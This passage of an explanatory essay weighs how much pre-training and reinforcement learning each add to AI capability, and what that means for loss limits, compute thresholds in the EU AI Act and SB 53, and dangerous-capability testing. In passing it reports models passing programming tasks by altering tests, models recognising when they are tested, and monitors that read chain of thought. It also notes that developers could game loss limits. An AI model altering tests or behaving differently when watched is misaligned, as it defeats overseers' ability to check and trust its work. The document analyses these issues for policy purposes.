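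Reinforcement learning also uses computing power for things that don't directly teach the model. Lambert says it is more expensive for the leading companies than small experiments suggest because long attempts use a lot of memory, other language models have to grade work that can't be checked automatically, and some tasks take hours or days. Monitoring adds to the expense. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% as much computing power as running those models. If a company adds a second grader or a stricter monitor, its spending on post-training rises even if the model learns the same things.

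A more efficient method of reinforcement learning would also lower that stage's share of computing power without changing how much it contributes to ability. Epoch AI considers it likely that reinforcement learning has become much more efficient since o1 and o3, but warns that there is little data on how its results improve with scale. Even the best split of computing power between stages doesn't measure how much each one contributes. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning was under 30%, but more than half of the final score could still appear during that stage.

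### Better data at the same cost

Pre-training has also improved in ways that don't show up in its computing budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in the recipes for building and training models from improvements in the training text. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered selection from the web. They then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text.

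They compared how much computation each combination of data and model recipe needed to reach a given score on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the models had learned from different kinds of text. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects alone explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they were fully independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold gain, with data responsible for about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale.

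Patel and Han think work on models was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the available memory. Their test used small models, on a budget about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and couldn't measure that benefit, so they don't conclude that work on models mattered little. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and would have to repeat a small, select collection many times. Noise in the benchmark scores adds to the uncertainty.

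The choice of tests may also favour the newer data. Developers of recent collections train filters to pick text that improves a model's results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of newer base models' lead on such tests came from preparation for the test task. Some of the twelvefold gain could therefore come from better preparation for multiple-choice questions.

If data has driven most of pre-training's progress, who or what wrote that data matters more. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic text can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse, which they call a crucial question. We therefore can't infer from the twelvefold figure how much of pre-training's recent progress came from training on the output of older, post-trained models.

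### What still counts as a base model?

In GPT-3's time, a base model was a general predictor of text. According to Singh, web text made up roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mix and 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's, though the two recipes may define that category differently. Code, science and mathematics have replaced much of the web text. NVIDIA's pre-training recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes three categories of data labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning), so the model trains on questions, answers and conversations long before fine-tuning begins.

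Developers have practical reasons to introduce such data earlier. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts of the network. When the data changes abruptly at the start of post-training, some experts can receive far too many tokens and others almost none. Singh argues that introducing the later data earlier reduces the need to correct this imbalance late in training. Akter and colleagues' results with early reasoning data are another reason to do so.

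People also use the words inconsistently for the same model. Tan and colleagues say they chose Llama-3-8B because it had not been through mid-training, which made for a clean comparison. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the annealing at the end of Llama 3's pre-training as mid-training. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe a coding agent that their company, Applied Compute, trained with "Kimi K3 as the base", although Moonshot had already put K3 through extensive reinforcement learning. In their sense, a base model is whatever model one starts from, so finding that "the base model could already do it" would not show that the ability came from pre-training.

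Singh proposes classifying training by method instead of stage, as either next-token learning from supplied text or reinforcement learning from feedback. This would correctly classify Tan and colleagues' reinforcement learning at whatever stage it happened. RLP is harder to classify because the model learns from feedback, but that feedback comes from ordinary text. Classifying by method also doesn't show where the data came from, since a reasoning trace generated by R1 counts as supplied text.

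Comparing saved versions of a model mostly avoids the problem of what to call each stage. A developer can save a copy of the weights, train it further in a known way and compare the two versions. Another method is to give several copies different training and then the same finishing steps, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues did. The difference in scores is due to the difference in training, whatever the developer calls it. The results can still depend on the choice of test and the order of stages, and outsiders need access to versions that companies often don't release.

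Such a comparison measures what a training run added to one model. To trace the source of an ability further back, researchers would also have to vary the model that wrote the data. They could have DeepSeek-V3's base model and R1 each add thoughts to the same pages, mid-train one copy of Llama on each set, and measure how much better the copy trained on R1's pages does. DeepSeek has released the weights of both models, so researchers outside the company could run this experiment.

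## What depends on the answer?

Companies and governments have to make rules for AI before anyone knows exactly how much each stage of training contributes. Limiting pre-training would slow the most important part of development if ability comes mainly from next-token prediction, but it would miss much of the progress if reinforcement learning adds a great deal of its own. In that case, a safety test run before reinforcement learning would also soon be out of date.

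### Common limits on pre-training loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to make the case for shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble.

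The proposal depends on one side of the stage debate being right, since Pachocki assumes that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. He expects models near the next threshold to have abilities that nobody is testing for yet, and to be harder to audit because they will more often recognise when someone is testing or training them.

Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on loss would account for but a limit on compute would not. METR's Ajeya Cotra also calls perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of limit.

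Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. The most obvious is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

One could reply that GPT-4.5 never received o3's reasoning training, and that if the purpose is to limit what a company could build from a base model, it may be right to stop the better base model first. But the same limit would have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Ivanov estimates that open models at a fixed loss gained about half as many points a year as the open frontier gained overall, which gives a rough idea of how much progress a cap would leave untouched. The real figure could be higher, because companies would move people and computing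 power into the uncapped stages, or lower, if reinforcement learning on an ageing base model brought diminishing returns.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could avoid the limit with little sacrifice by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For example, a company whose limit applied to code could hold some code back from pre-training and train on it during fine-tuning instead. It could also call the last part of its next-token training "post-training" and measure the loss before that part began. This would be hard to police because the boundary between the stages is blurred.

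Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same problem in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Loss may therefore work better as a measure that companies share in good faith than as one that a regulator enforces.

Davidmanheim's own objection is that loss per token depends on the tokeniser. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A model with a loss of 0.57 on three-character tokens would be past a limit of 0.70, while one with a loss of 0.72 on four-character tokens would not, although the second predicts text slightly better. Several OpenAI employees answered that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. The arithmetic is easy, but the companies would also need to measure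 their models on the same text, which would have to be text that none of them had trained on.

### Would a cap make reinforcement learning riskier?

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pre-training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend). For example, if a model can pass a programming task by altering the tests, reinforcement learning will make it more likely to alter tests. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and automatic checks a model trains on), and 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic found flawed environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

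Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't fully support his objection. It shows that bad environments can cause bad behaviour, which a company might prevent by fixing the environments, but not that a given gain in ability is more dangerous when it comes from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Still, a company that suddenly expanded reinforcement learning to make up for a cap would have many more environments to check and less time to check each one.

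Researchers may soon be able to test this worry more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If misaligned traits kept spreading in sound environments as training went on, the case against capping only pre-training would be strong. If they stopped spreading once the researchers repaired the environments, Kaplan's third objection would mostly be an argument for better quality control.

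Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For a period after training a new model, a company would not develop stronger AI using internal models that could advance the frontier. This is partly an answer to another weakness of limits on individual models, which Lorica also mentions: companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman adds that if someone then stole the accumulated methods, the pause would probably end suddenly.

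Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a different approach that almost entirely avoids the stage question. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They prefer a narrower definition of capabilities work than the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. Theirs would leave companies free to use the rest of their computing power on safety, and outsiders free to use the models. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Regulators wouldn't need to know whether pre-training or reinforcement learning matters more, but they would have to decide what each large computing job was for.

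If companies found that further reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model soon stopped helping, a limit on loss would also limit the capability of finished models, and the advice on loss limits would change. Cognition's experience is evidence against this, since its second attempt at training Kimi K3 brought much larger gains than its first. For now, a limit that doesn't also cover the finished model would leave companies a lot of room to make that model more capable.

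### Laws that count computing power

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more capable AI would come from bigger pre-training runs. By then, companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering.

The EU's AI Act does take account of later training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total. The developer must then evaluate the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages before the articles), the total covers all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training,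 synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also fits this description.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model crosses the threshold, although neither stage would have crossed it alone. The computing power that the finished model uses to answer a customer's question doesn't count, even though it is part of what makes a reasoning model capable.

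A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it under the Act. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest, as an indicative test, that the modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. These fallback thresholds could easily matter for a model such as Kimi K3, because Moonshot hasn't published the usual figures for its main pre-training run.

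If reinforcement learning adds real ability, the one-third threshold for becoming a provider is far too high. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly in mathematics with far less computing power than that, and another company that had trained V3 the same way would probably have stayed well below the threshold. Distillation can transfer an ability with even less computing power counted, because the recital mentions the power used to generate synthetic data but not the power used to train the model that generated it.

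If post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, the 10²⁵ total may be too strict for a model with a modest base and a very long run of reinforcement learning, because much of the counted computation only made the model more reliable. The one-third threshold for modifiers would still be too high to catch everyone who brings out a dangerous ability, which may take only a few examples. But the original developer's model would already have had that ability, and the developer could have looked for it, so it makes more sense to place the duty on the developer than to lower the threshold for modifiers.

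Models can also become more capable over time without crossing a fixed compute threshold, whichever view is right, because better data and methods produce more capability from the same amount of compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, many Claude models from 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic's count includes every stage, some of the strongest models in the world fall below California's threshold. The EU has more room to adjust, because the Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results.

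To decide whether a third is the right fraction, regulators would need to compare many modified models with their originals and know how much computing power each modification used. They would also need to know how much of each gain a good prompt or repeated sampling could have recovered from the original model. If modifications that used little computing power often brought gains that neither method could recover, regulators should lower the fraction or replace it with a test of ability.

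### Testing for dangerous abilities

A developer that tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons wants to know what people could do with it, including people who train it further. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Some base models that did poorly on school mathematics did much better with very little extra information, and there is no obvious reason why dangerous knowledge should always be easier to detect.

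A very low success rate can matter if the user can check the results quickly. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a security flaw once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who could test each attempt automatically would have a 63% chance of finding at least one working exploit in 1,000 attempts. The same success rate would be nearly useless for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to check. Reinforcement learning that only made the model more reliable would therefore change the biological risk more than the cyber risk.

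In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much various techniques could improve a model after its main training. They covered tools, prompting methods, software that guides a model through a task, ways of choosing among several answers, and data generated for fine-tuning. They measured each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a technique had a gain of 5 on a task, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and using that technique would do as well as one trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations without it. Most techniques had an estimated gain of more than 5, and some more than 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

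The survey included no new experiments and predates o1, so its factors describe earlier models and don't provide a safety margin for current ones. But it established that results from testing a model without tools or good prompts could be badly out of date within months, even if nobody retrained the model.

Some evaluators now allow for this by making more than one estimate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict the test score. The low forecast assumes an unoptimised agent with no extra computing power to think. The high one allows for better tools, prompts and supporting software. The gap between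 them suggests how much a quick test can miss, but neither forecast covers what another long run of reinforcement learning might add.

OpenAI went further in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues simulated a capable attacker by training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

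This practice makes sense on either view of post-training, because it would reveal a hidden ability and might also create a new one. But it shows only what one team could achieve with the methods it had at the time. For example, Cognition's second attempt with Kimi K3, two months after its first, produced a model that was much better at exploiting security flaws.

Tests with human participants also depend on which version of the model is used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack with or without access to a model. The difference in their success rates directly measures how much the model helps. However, novices given a lightly tuned version may never see what a more skilled user could train it to do.

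To learn how often to repeat such tests, developers could give a base model a fixed, generous amount of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on dangerous tasks, then compare its scores with those of later products built on the same base. If the later products rarely scored higher, one thorough test per base model would be enough for most later versions. If they often did, developers would need to test again after every large run of reinforcement learning, and so would anyone who trained an open model extensively.
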